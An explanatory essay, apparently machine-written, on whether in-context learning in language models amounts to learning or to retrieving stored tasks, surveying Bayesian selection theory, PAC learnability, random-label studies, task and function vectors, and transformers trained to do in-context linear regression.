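# When does in-context adaptation count as learning rather than retrieval?

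## What in-context learning is, and what "learning" and "retrieval" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on a very large body of text. This training, called pretraining, happens before anyone uses the model. A user then supplies a prompt, and the model continues it. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye". A capable model continues with "au revoir". The prompt never mentions French or translation, and the weights don't change, yet the two pairs have changed what the model does with "goodbye".

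In-context learning is this kind of improvement, which comes from material in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made it widely known in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and tested it on more than two dozen datasets, typically with 10 to 100 examples in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with more. They chose their terms to stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises a pattern from training.

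The French prompt shows why they were careful. Two greetings contain no information about how to say goodbye in French, so "au revoir" must have come from pretraining. Another prompt might pair "cat" with "fdw" and "dog" with "grj", and then give "sun". Someone who had never seen the code could notice that each letter moves three places along the alphabet and answer "vxq". Someone who already knew the code, which is called the Caesar cipher, would give the same answer after recognising it, so the answer alone does not show whether the person worked out the rule or remembered it.

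### Tasks and task families

Suppose the prompt contains *k* examples, each an input *x* with its correct output *y*, followed by a new input, the query. The model computes a prediction ŷ from all of it:

ŷ = F(x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, which pretraining fixes. Only the examples and the query vary from prompt to prompt. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) uses essentially this setting, and most theoretical work on the subject uses some version of it.

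A task is one particular mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "shift every letter by three" or the linear function *y* = 2*x* + 1. A task family is a set of tasks with the same form and different parameters, such as all letter shifts or all straight lines. A task can be new to a model even if its family is not. Only 25 letter shifts change anything, and a model's training data could easily include all of them. But if any letter may stand for any other, there are 26 factorial ciphers, about 4 × 10²⁶, and no training corpus could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. A model might still have been trained on thousands of these ciphers and learned how letter substitution works in general. When one researcher calls a test task "unseen" and another calls it familiar, the first may mean the specific task and the second its family.

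### Two things called retrieval

When people say a model "retrieves" rather than learns, they usually mean task selection, in which the task is already in the model's weights and the examples only identify it. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls this task recognition and contrasts it with task learning, the ability to pick up input-output mappings that were absent from pretraining. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) uses "task retrieval" for much the same thing as task recognition.

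Retrieval can also mean prompt lookup, in which the model finds the examples in the prompt most similar to the query and copies or averages their outputs. This needs no stored task. Suppose the examples are 1 → 3 and 2 → 5, and the query is 10. Copying the nearest example's output gives 5, averaging the two outputs gives 4, and the line through both points gives 21. This one distant query is enough to distinguish lookup from use of the linear rule, but not to tell whether the model had already stored *y* = 2*x* + 1 or worked it out from the examples, since the answer is 21 either way.

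Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, separated selection from lookup in eight models of up to 40 billion weights. To detect selection, they translated the model's internal state at an example's output into a ranking of words and checked how high a word describing the task ranked. After France → Paris and Germany → Berlin, the word "capital" reached the top in the seventeenth layer. When they replaced the two cities with "bar" and "foo", it ranked far lower. In datasets where the models showed no sign of recognising the task, the models copied the label of an example similar to the query, right or wrong, if the prompt contained one. Otherwise, they tended to repeat the label of the first example.

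Lookup may also explain part of what happens in very long prompts with many examples. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) describes an experiment in which Bertsch and colleagues restricted how information could pass between the examples in a prompt. Their results suggested that adding examples helped mostly because the model could find ones similar to the new input. The experiment covered only classification, though, where copying a label often works well.

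Whether lookup counts as learning is partly a matter of taste. Lampinen and colleagues consider a network trained to repeat, after a delay, whatever vector it was given at the start. They admit that this hardly seems like learning, but the network can reproduce vectors that never occurred in its training, and they accept it as a minimal case of learning.

### Bayes' rule with three stored tasks

The standard mathematical form of task selection is Bayesian inference. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), like much earlier theory, models the training data as a mixture of tasks. A task's frequency in the mixture is its prior, the weight it has before any examples arrive. Bayes' rule gives each task's posterior, its weight after the examples, by multiplying its prior by the probability that the task would have produced those examples, then rescaling so that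 the weights of all the tasks add up to one.

Suppose a model has stored exactly three tasks: add two (prior 0.5), double (0.3), and square (0.2). The examples are slightly noisy, so each task yields its correct output with probability 0.9 and each of ten wrong numbers with probability 0.01. The prompt contains 2 → 4 and 3 → 6.

| Stored task | Prior | After 2 → 4 | Probability of 3 → 6 | After both examples |
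|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| Double | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| Square | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

The example 2 → 4 changes nothing, because all three tasks turn 2 into 4. The example 3 → 6 fits only doubling. Multiplying the weights by the probabilities gives 0.005, 0.27 and 0.002, which add up to 0.277. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The second example changes the best prediction for the query 5 from 7 to 10.

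The model can answer wrongly if the true task is missing from the list. Suppose the true task is tripling and the examples are 2 → 6 and 3 → 9. No stored task fits the first example, but squaring fits the second, so squaring gets about 96% of the weight. When asked about 5, the model answers 25 instead of 15, with high confidence. More examples of tripling would not help, because a task with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero.

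However, Bayes' rule doesn't restrict the list to stored tasks. If the prior covers every rule of the form "multiply by *a*", including values of *a* that never came up in training, the same procedure settles on *a* = 3. Most people would call that fitting a parameter to data. To tell whether a model selects from stored tasks, researchers therefore need to know which prior its predictions match, not just that they agree with Bayes' rule.

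### Three definitions of learning

"Learning" is no better defined than "retrieval". Kirsch and colleagues give about the most permissive definition in machine learning, under which a function from examples and a query to a prediction is a learning algorithm if its predictions improve as the set of examples grows. The definition does not mention weights, so a model with fixed weights can satisfy it. Pure selection can satisfy it too, since the three-task model above went from a wrong answer to a right one when it received a second example. Kirsch and colleagues therefore assess improvement separately from generalisation to unseen tasks.

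A stricter definition, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which treated learning as acquiring knowledge without explicit programming. A class of tasks is PAC learnable if, for any error tolerance ε and failure probability δ, however small, there is some number of examples beyond which, for every task in the class, the learner's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The error is measured on new inputs from the same distribution as the examples. If the outputs are noisy, a common version counts only the error above the unavoidable minimum.

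Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, adapted this to a frozen model. Their version has two sample sizes, one for pretraining and one for the prompt, and the same fixed weights must serve every task in the class. They proved that a model pretrained on a mixture of tasks meets the definition, with a number of examples that grows only polynomially as ε and δ shrink. The proof assumes that the tasks are distinguishable from one another and that each has at least some minimum prior, for the reason the tripling example illustrates. The test tasks are components of the pretraining mixture. In the proof, the prompt shifts weight among tasks that the model already has, just as the examples did in the table.

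By their own account, then, the mechanism is identification more than learning, but it still satisfies the PAC definition. Picking the right rule from a finite list is a textbook case of PAC learning, wherever the list came from. The definition also gives no guarantee for inputs from a different distribution. That gap matters to de Wynter (2025), who accepts in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition but finds that it generalises poorly to unseen tasks.

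Psychologists have had the same argument about animals. Many of their definitions of learning require a lasting change inside the organism. A prompt makes no lasting change to a model's weights, so by these definitions "in-context learning" looks like a misnomer. Other psychologists define learning functionally, as a change in behaviour that results from regularities in the environment. *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups*, by Jan De Houwer and Sean Hughes, extends this definition well beyond organisms. In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, De Houwer called the definition "mechanism-free" and explained that one-off reactions do not qualify, because the change has to come from a regularity such as repeated exposure to a stimulus or two stimuli occurring together.

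A list of countries paired with their capitals is a regularity in that sense. If the list is the reason a model responds to "Italy" with "Rome", the model has learned, whether or not it had already stored the task. The functional definition does not require improvement, so a model that picks up a false pattern from mislabelled examples has also learned, although its accuracy has gone down.

All three definitions therefore count in-context learning in a model with fixed weights as learning, but they also count task selection. Distinguishing learning from selection requires a further condition, such as success on a mapping the model could not have acquired during pretraining.

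### Why fixed weights do not settle the question

Fixed weights do not by themselves rule out learning. For example, a statistics program that fits a line to data runs the same code on every dataset and keeps the fitted slope in working memory until it closes. A language model's working memory is its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes in-context learning, which adapts behaviour through activations, from fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen task and adapts behaviour by updating the weights.

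The line between the two is also less firm than it looks. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that one can rewrite the effect of a prompt as a change of weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, built from blocks in which an attention layer gathers information from the earlier text into a vector and a second network then processes that vector. The second network begins by multiplying the vector by a weight matrix *W*. Let *a* be the vector without the examples and *a* + *d* the vector with them. Then

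W(a + d) = (W + Δ)a, where Δ = W d aᵀ / (aᵀa).

If *a* is not zero, multiplying Δ by *a* gives *Wd*, so the two sides are equal. The block gives the same output with the examples and weights *W* as it does without the examples and with weights *W* + Δ. The model never computes Δ, so the weight change is only another way to describe the same result.

This refutes the argument from fixed weights, but being equivalent to a weight update isn't enough to make in-context learning real learning. Dherin and colleagues point out that the result holds for any prompt, including one with no examples, and for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training, when it has learned nothing. With simplified attention and specially chosen weights, Δ does correspond to a step of fitting a line to the examples. Whether it does anything similar in a real model is an empirical question, because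 it depends on what pretraining has put into the weights.

### Four positions

There are at least four positions on whether in-context adaptation is learning or retrieval, though *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues) describes a field split between two, memorisation and genuine algorithms. On the selection view, which Wies and colleagues formalised, the examples identify a task that the model acquired in pretraining. On the learned-algorithm view, pretraining produces a general procedure for fitting new tasks, as in the experiments surveyed in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023), where small transformers matched standard regression on linear functions they had never seen. On the composition view, the model builds a new task out of familiar parts, for example by finding a stored template and filling it with new words. On the fourth view, the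 difference is one of degree, or there is no real difference. Brown and colleagues had already placed recognition and learning from scratch on a single spectrum, and remarked that it is also unclear which things humans learn from scratch.

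## The view that examples pick out a task the model already knows

The selection view starts from cases like the French prompt, where the answer has to come from pretraining. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the examples in such a prompt can only show GPT-3 which of its abilities to use and what form the answer should take. They called this "task location" and thought the title of the GPT-3 paper, which describes language models as few-shot learners, was misleading.

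If examples only locate a task, other ways of locating it should work as well. Reynolds and McDonell tested this on French-to-English translation, using BLEU, a score for overlap with human reference translations. They gave the larger of two GPT-3 versions a bare format, with "French:" before the source phrase and "English:" after it. With no examples, this format scored 33.3, while OpenAI's format scored 27.9 with ten examples when they re-ran it. Adding one example to the bare format lowered its score to 27.6, and ten examples only brought it back to 33.4. From the outputs, they found that the model had treated the single example as part of a continuing story. A correct example shouldn't make a learner worse at translation, but it can easily mislead a model about what kind of text to continue.

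However, these results cover only one language pair and one test. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples, higher than any of the new prompts achieved, and Reynolds and McDonell couldn't repeat that run because of limits on the interface. Translation is also the most favourable case for their view. Success without examples proves that the model already had the ability, but it isn't evidence of what examples do when the model can't already do the task.

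### Inferring a hidden concept

Pretraining only trains a model to predict the next piece of text, so it isn't obvious why the model should treat examples as evidence about a task. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that models learn to do this because documents are coherent. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Inferring that a document is a biography therefore helps a model predict the next sentence.

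In their mathematical version, every document has a hidden concept θ, which plays the part of the task. (In this section θ stands for a concept and no longer for the weights.) To generate a document, one first draws θ from a prior p(θ). The concept then fixes the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token, meaning a word or piece of a word, at each step. Xie and colleagues assume that pretraining has fitted the resulting distribution perfectly. Now suppose that a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". The model's prediction for the next token *y* is

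p(y | prompt) = ∫ p(y | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ.

This averages the predictions under each concept, weighted by the concept's posterior probability. The calculation is the same as in the table of three arithmetic tasks, but with an integral instead of a sum.

The average turns into selection if the posterior piles up on the concept behind the prompt, θ*. After *k* examples, the weight of a rival concept θ relative to θ* is

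p(θ | prompt) / p(θ* | prompt) = [p(θ) / p(θ*)] · exp(k · r(θ)),

where r(θ) is the logarithm of p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*), divided by *k*. If r(θ) settles at some negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. For instance, if each example is typically half as probable under the rival as under θ*, ten examples divide the rival's relative weight by 1,024.

Prompts, however, don't look like documents. Biographies hardly ever jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such a jump may be less improbable under the wrong concept. If each join between examples favours the wrong concept by a factor of 1.5, each example multiplies that concept's relative weight by 0.75 instead of 0.5, and ten examples still cut it to about 6% of its initial value. If each join favoured the wrong concept by a factor of more than two, adding examples would make the prediction worse. Xie and colleagues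 proved that the prediction converges to the best possible one as the number of examples grows, if the evidence inside each example outweighs the worst distortion from the joins. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join. Some of that evidence is in the inputs, since a list of famous names suggests biographies before any nationality appears.

To test this, they built a synthetic dataset, GINC, with five concepts and 1,000 documents totalling about ten million tokens. They trained small transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time) on it and prompted them with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. More examples didn't help when the training data contained only one concept or consisted of random transitions. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five new concepts. The models showed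 some of the same odd behaviour as GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 points, and in some settings accuracy was higher with no examples than with a few, much as Reynolds and McDonell had found for translation.

The models failed on new concepts, as expected if they were selecting from a stored list. But training on only five concepts puts very little pressure on a network to learn anything more general than a list, so the result can't be extended to models trained on millions of kinds of text. The theory doesn't cover new concepts, because it assumes that θ* is one of the pretraining concepts.

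### Random labels

If examples only identify a task, it may not matter much whether their labels are right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, including GPT-3. They scored each model both by the probability of the label given the input and by the probability of the input given the label, and counted the combinations as twelve models. The 26 datasets covered tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting paraphrases and answering multiple-choice questions, though the largest models ran on only six of the datasets. Each prompt contained 16 examples, with either the correct labels or labels drawn at random from the permitted set.

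Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still did much better than prompts without examples. In follow-up runs, Min and colleagues made every label wrong. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the improvement it got from examples on multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

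Other changes to the prompt often lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. When the prompt listed only inputs or only labels, models did about as badly as they did with no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned new tasks if learning strictly means capturing the mapping in the examples, but that they had under a broader definition that includes adapting to the kind of input, the set of labels and the format.

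The experiment is good evidence that these models already knew how to tell a positive review from a negative one. It is much weaker evidence that models can't learn a mapping from a prompt, because random labels contain no mapping to learn. A person who knew about film reviews and received 16 of them with random ratings would probably also fall back on prior knowledge. Labels that follow a consistent but unfamiliar rule are a fairer test, and larger models have proved more sensitive to them. Min and colleagues acknowledge some of this, noting that GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news and that Kim and colleagues later found a substantial drop in classification performance with negated labels. They also predict, based on their view, that in-context learning may not work on a task whose mapping the model doesn't already have.

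Wies and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation for the random-label result. Their PAC theorem improves on the proof by Xie and colleagues, which needed infinitely many examples. The new theorem needs only a finite number, allows for imperfect pretraining, and covers mixtures of tasks in general. The central step is that the probability of the prompt under any wrong task, divided by its probability under the right one, falls exponentially with the number of examples. The rate depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tasks, which measures how much evidence a typical example gives for one task over the other. They state that this still holds for prompts with randomly flipped labels, which fits their view that examples identify a task more than they teach it.

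The flipped-label result depends on how different the tasks are. Wies and colleagues assume that every token has at least some minimum probability *c* under every task. In their model a label is a single token, so on average it can supply at most log(1/*c*) of evidence, and the theorem requires the divergence between tasks to be larger than that. Two tasks that share their inputs and differ only in how they label them, such as sentiment classification with ordinary and reversed labels, therefore fall outside the theorem. It does apply when the inputs identify the task, as when a model has to tell film reviews from trivia questions.

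### Vectors that stand in for the examples

Besides the behavioural and mathematical evidence for selection, two groups in 2023 found compact internal states in models that could replace the examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right continuation is "Yellow". They ran the model on the examples with a dummy query, "Plum", and copied its internal state at the last arrow from an intermediate layer. Then they ran it on "Corn →" alone and replaced the state at the arrow with the copy. The copy came from the run on "Plum", so it couldn't contain the answer for corn.

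Across 18 simple tasks and several models, using the vector in place of examples kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting, compared with 10–20% with neither examples nor vector. When the vector conflicted with examples in the prompt, the model usually followed the vector. For instance, when the examples turned verbs into the past tense but the vector came from a task that adds "-ing", the model added "-ing" 95% of the time. Vectors from different sets of examples of the same task clustered together, and when Hendel and colleagues translated them into words, the top-ranked words sometimes named the task, even though the name had never appeared in the prompt.

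In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced a similar vector to particular attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. They gave the model a prompt with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. They tested every head this way and identified a small group, ten in GPT-J. The sum of those heads' average outputs is the task's function vector.

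Adding this vector to a query without examples raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, counting only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in running text. GPT-J normally continued "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector it wrote "tous les jours". The vector does more than make certain output words more likely. When Todd and colleagues replaced the antonym vector with one built to match its 100 most prominent words, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%.

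*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) examines whether models rely on function-vector heads in ordinary use by comparing them with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Many researchers had taken this simple form of prompt lookup to be the main mechanism. In 12 models with up to 7 billion weights, disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy with ten examples more than disabling induction heads did, and the gap was wider in larger models. In models above a billion weights, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy no more than disabling random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed intact. Many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads early in training and changed later.

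More recent work has mostly extended the method. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors transfer tasks in Qwen3 models but could not yet get Gemma 3 to perform the task without examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a way to find the relevant heads with one run of the model per prompt, instead of the search that Todd and colleagues used.

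### Address or fitted parameters

Researchers interpret these vectors in opposite ways, as selecting a known task or as the result of learning one. The support for selection looks strong because a single vector seems too small to contain a whole task. Todd and colleagues compare their vectors to function references in programming, short labels that let one part of a program call a procedure stored elsewhere. Hendel and colleagues, describing nearly the same object, treat the early layers as a learning algorithm that compresses the examples into the parameters of a function, as a regression program reduces a dataset to a slope. The later layers then apply the function to the query.

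For most of the tasks in these studies, the vector is more naturally read as an address for a task the model already knows. A vector extracted from prompts about the capitals of other countries makes the model answer "Rome" for Italy, and that fact can only have come from the weights. But a vector may also combine an address with a parameter. For example, a model shown examples of multiplication by 3.7 could infer the number from them, and the vector could hold both that number and the address of a multiplication routine learned in pretraining.

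Function vectors also have more structure than arbitrary labels. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the one for giving the capital of the first country, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The resulting vector should make the model give the capital of the last country. GPT-J did so 60% of the time, compared with 32% when prompted with ten examples. The same method worked only 6% of the time for translation into French.

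Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector works like one extra example, formed as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. They derived this for simplified transformers trained on linear regression, then tested a consequence of it in a real model. In their simplified setting, fitting a linear rule to a single example yields a matrix *W* of rank one, so all its outputs lie along one line. If *W* must turn the vector *u* into *v* and also *v* into *u*, then both are outputs and lie on that line, so *v* = *cu* for some number *c*. Applying *W* twice must give back *u*, so *c*² = 1, and *v* can only be *u* or −*u*. A task vector should therefore fail on most tasks that require mapping in both directions.

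It did fail in LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023. Given ten examples that swap the case of letters (a → A, B → b), the model was right every time with the full prompt and 55% of the time with the task vector, although the vector did well on each direction alone. The vector did better on copying and antonyms, which roughly correspond to *v* = *u* and *v* = −*u*, with 98% and 73% accuracy. The derivation doesn't apply to a full language model, but the failures match the pattern it predicts. The failures also mean that the vector leaves out something the model uses when it has the whole prompt.

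Dong and colleagues' regression experiments fit the address reading less well. Each problem had freshly drawn random coefficients, so a vector had no stored problem to point to, but task vectors still formed and worked about as well as a single example. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports task vectors on GINC, where the training data has only five concepts and an address would be enough. Finding a task vector therefore doesn't show whether it carries an address or a slope. Yin and Steinhardt's experiments don't settle this either, since disabling a head would do the same damage in both cases.

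### When the hidden concept is continuous

The theory has a similar gap. Suppose that the hidden concept is the slope *a* of a line through the origin, so that *y* = *ax* plus noise of variance σ², and that *a* has a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ². Xie and colleagues' recipe is to find the posterior over concepts and average their predictions. For a query *x*, this gives the prediction â*x*, where

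â = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + σ²/τ²).

This formula is ridge regression, a standard way to fit a line to data. For the examples 1 → 3.1 and 2 → 5.9, with σ²/τ² equal to 0.1, the slope is 14.9/5.1, or about 2.92. The arithmetic is the same whether we describe the model as identifying the concept "slope 2.92" or as estimating a slope from two data points.

Xie and colleagues' theory allows for continuous concepts, some of which may be so close to θ* that the examples can't rule them out. Their second theorem shows that these concepts make nearly the same predictions as θ*, so the extra error is small and shrinks as the examples get longer. The proof uses Fisher information, which in ordinary statistics measures how precisely data determine a parameter.

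Wies and colleagues' theorem excludes this case because it requires every task to have at least some minimum prior probability. Priors add up to one, so a minimum of 0.001 allows at most 1,000 tasks, whereas a continuous prior gives each slope a probability of zero. Their distinction between identifying a task and learning it therefore assumes a finite list of tasks. A model that had stored only the slopes 2, 3 and 5 would settle on 3 if the noise was small and answer 30 for the query 10, while the ridge formula gives about 29.2. Comparing a model's answers with those of a stored-task predictor can show which prior the model uses.

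## The view that the model runs a learning algorithm it acquired in training

A model that selects from a stored list of linear functions should do badly on one that isn't on the list. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) tested this by training a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights from scratch, on numbers instead of text. Each training prompt used a new linear function, which multiplied each of 20 variables by its own coefficient and added up the results. They drew the coefficients and the inputs at random from a normal distribution. The transformer had to predict the output for each input from the input-output pairs before it. Over 500,000 training steps of 64 prompts each, it saw 32 million functions.

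They then tested it on newly drawn functions and compared it with least squares, the standard method, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the total squared error on the examples. The examples contained no noise, so least squares makes no errors once it has 20 examples, enough to determine the 20 coefficients. On a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It also stayed close to least squares with fewer than 20 examples.

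Garg and colleagues calculated that a model working from memory, always using the best of the 32 million coefficient vectors from training, would have an error of about 0.2, more than 300 times the transformer's error after 40 examples. They also repeated the training with only 10,000 different vectors. The best of those would give an error of about 0.5, but the transformer did almost as well as before. Raventós and colleagues later studied how few training tasks are enough. A model could in principle blend stored vectors instead of picking one, but finding the right blend is the original regression problem again, because any 20 independent vectors can be blended to produce any coefficient vector.

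Looking up similar examples in the prompt doesn't explain the result either. In one test, all the example inputs shared the same pattern of positive and negative signs, so the query almost always lay in a different region from the examples. Averaging the nearest examples works badly there, but the transformer's error after 40 examples was only 0.004. However, the transformer wasn't running a fully general version of least squares. Making all the inputs three times larger raised its error to 0.58, whereas least squares would still have been exact.

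Other families of functions gave similar results. When only three of the 20 coefficients were non-zero, a transformer trained on such functions had an error of 0.09 after ten examples, against 0.08 for Lasso, a standard method for sparse functions. On small random neural networks, a transformer given 100 examples did as well as a network of the same design as the target, which Garg and colleagues trained on those examples. On random decision trees, a transformer had an error of 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which were all the trees used. This comparison somewhat favors the transformer because it was trained on exactly this distribution of trees and XGBoost is a general-purpose program, but the transformer still had to work out each new tree from the prompt.

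### Comparing predictions with known algorithms

Two methods can have the same average error and still disagree about individual answers. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, therefore compared a transformer's predictions directly with those of several textbook algorithms. They used linear functions of eight variables and a 16-layer transformer. Its predictions differed from those of least squares by a squared difference of less than 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Nearest neighbours, and a single step of gradient descent, were much further away. (Gradient descent improves parameters step by step, each time changing them in the direction that reduces the error fastest.)

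The comparison is most informative with fewer than eight examples, because infinitely many linear functions then fit them perfectly. With two variables and the single example (1, 1) → 2, for instance, the coefficients (2, 0) and (1, 1) both work. By convention, least squares takes the shortest coefficient vector that fits, here (1, 1). The transformer's predictions followed the same rule on the eight-variable problems. The shortest vector is also the best guess if the coefficients are known to come from a normal distribution centred on zero.

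When Akyürek and colleagues added noise, the transformer's predictions best matched ridge regression, the method derived from the continuous version of the selection theory. For every combination of noise and coefficient spread they tried, the best-matching ridge term was σ²/τ², the value that Bayes' rule prescribes. So the predictions fit a broad prior over all linear functions, not a prior over the ones the transformer had seen.

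Transformers with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression even without noise, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. A one-layer transformer was closest to one step of gradient descent, although the match was poor.

Akyürek and colleagues also looked for the intermediate results of regression inside a transformer trained on four-variable problems. They trained small networks, called probes, to read these quantities from its activations. The probes could recover the sum of each input times its label from around the seventh layer and the fitted coefficients from around the twelfth, which is the order in which regression needs them. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the transformer uses it, so this evidence is weaker than the match in predictions.

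*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that ordinary least squares also fits the usual description of an in-context learner. A statistician wrote least squares, whereas the transformer acquired its procedure by training on prompts.

### How an attention layer can take a gradient step

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) describes one way for a transformer to do this. Suppose there are *k* examples and the average squared error of the coefficients *w* is

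L(w) = (1/2k) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

The factor of ½ only makes the derivative tidier. The gradient, which points in the direction of fastest increase, is (1/k) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. A gradient step subtracts it from *w* after multiplying it by the learning rate η, a number that sets the size of the step. If *w* starts at zero, the term w·xᵢ disappears and the new coefficients are

w = (η/k) Σ yᵢ xᵢ.

The prediction for a query *x* is the dot product of these coefficients with *x*:

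ŷ = (η/k) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

The gradient-step formula weights each label by the dot product of its input with the new input. An attention layer can compute this weighted sum exactly. At each position in the text, it forms a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the current query vector with the key at every position, then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. In linear attention, a simplified form, the weight is just the dot product, so the output is Σ valueᵢ (keyᵢ·query). If each key is an example's input, each value is its label and the query vector is the new input, this output matches the gradient-step formula except for the constant η/k, which the layer's output matrix can supply.

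For example, take the function *y* = 2*a* + 3*b*, with two examples and the query (2, 1). The correct answer is 7.

| Input | Label | Dot product with the query | Label times dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 3 | 15 |

The products add up to 19. With η = 0.8 and two examples, η/k is 0.4, so the prediction is 7.6. Computing the coefficients first gives the same answer, because *w* is 0.4 × (7, 5), or (2.8, 2), and its dot product with (2, 1) is 7.6.

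A second layer can take a second step, but the first layer must also replace each label with its residual, which is the label minus the new coefficients' prediction. The predictions are 2.8 for the first example and 4.8 for the second, so the residuals are −0.8 and 0.2. The second layer applies the same formula to these residuals and gets 0.4 × (−0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3) = −0.4, which lowers the prediction to 7.2.

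With only one layer, this learning algorithm is equivalent to a form of prompt lookup, as von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge. It predicts by summing the examples' labels, giving more weight to examples similar to the query, which statisticians call kernel smoothing. A second layer makes them different because it corrects the errors of a fitted function, and plain lookup has no such function.

A hand-built construction only proves that a transformer could work this way, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten variables and ten examples. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights closely matched the construction. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that performed just as well. The trained and hand-built layers also got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training.

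Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers instead implement a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope and so needs far fewer steps. The disagreement matters more for understanding transformers than for deciding whether they learn in context, since both methods fit coefficients to the examples.

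The construction also leaves out softmax, the function that ordinary attention uses to make its weights positive and add up to one. A single softmax layer couldn't match gradient descent, though two attention heads together came close. The construction also needs each input and its label in the same token, while ordinary text has them in separate tokens. A two-layer model apparently used its first layer to copy each pair into one token. Von Oswald and colleagues say that their results cover small transformers and simple regression problems, and that gradient descent may be only one of many ways in-context learning works.

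### Do language models do the same?

The researchers trained all these transformers on prompts made of examples from the same family of problems they then used for testing. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) objects that this is weak evidence about language models, which acquire in-context learning from ordinary text. A transformer trained only on regression problems would be expected to learn regression. Garg and colleagues had already left open how far language models do anything similar.

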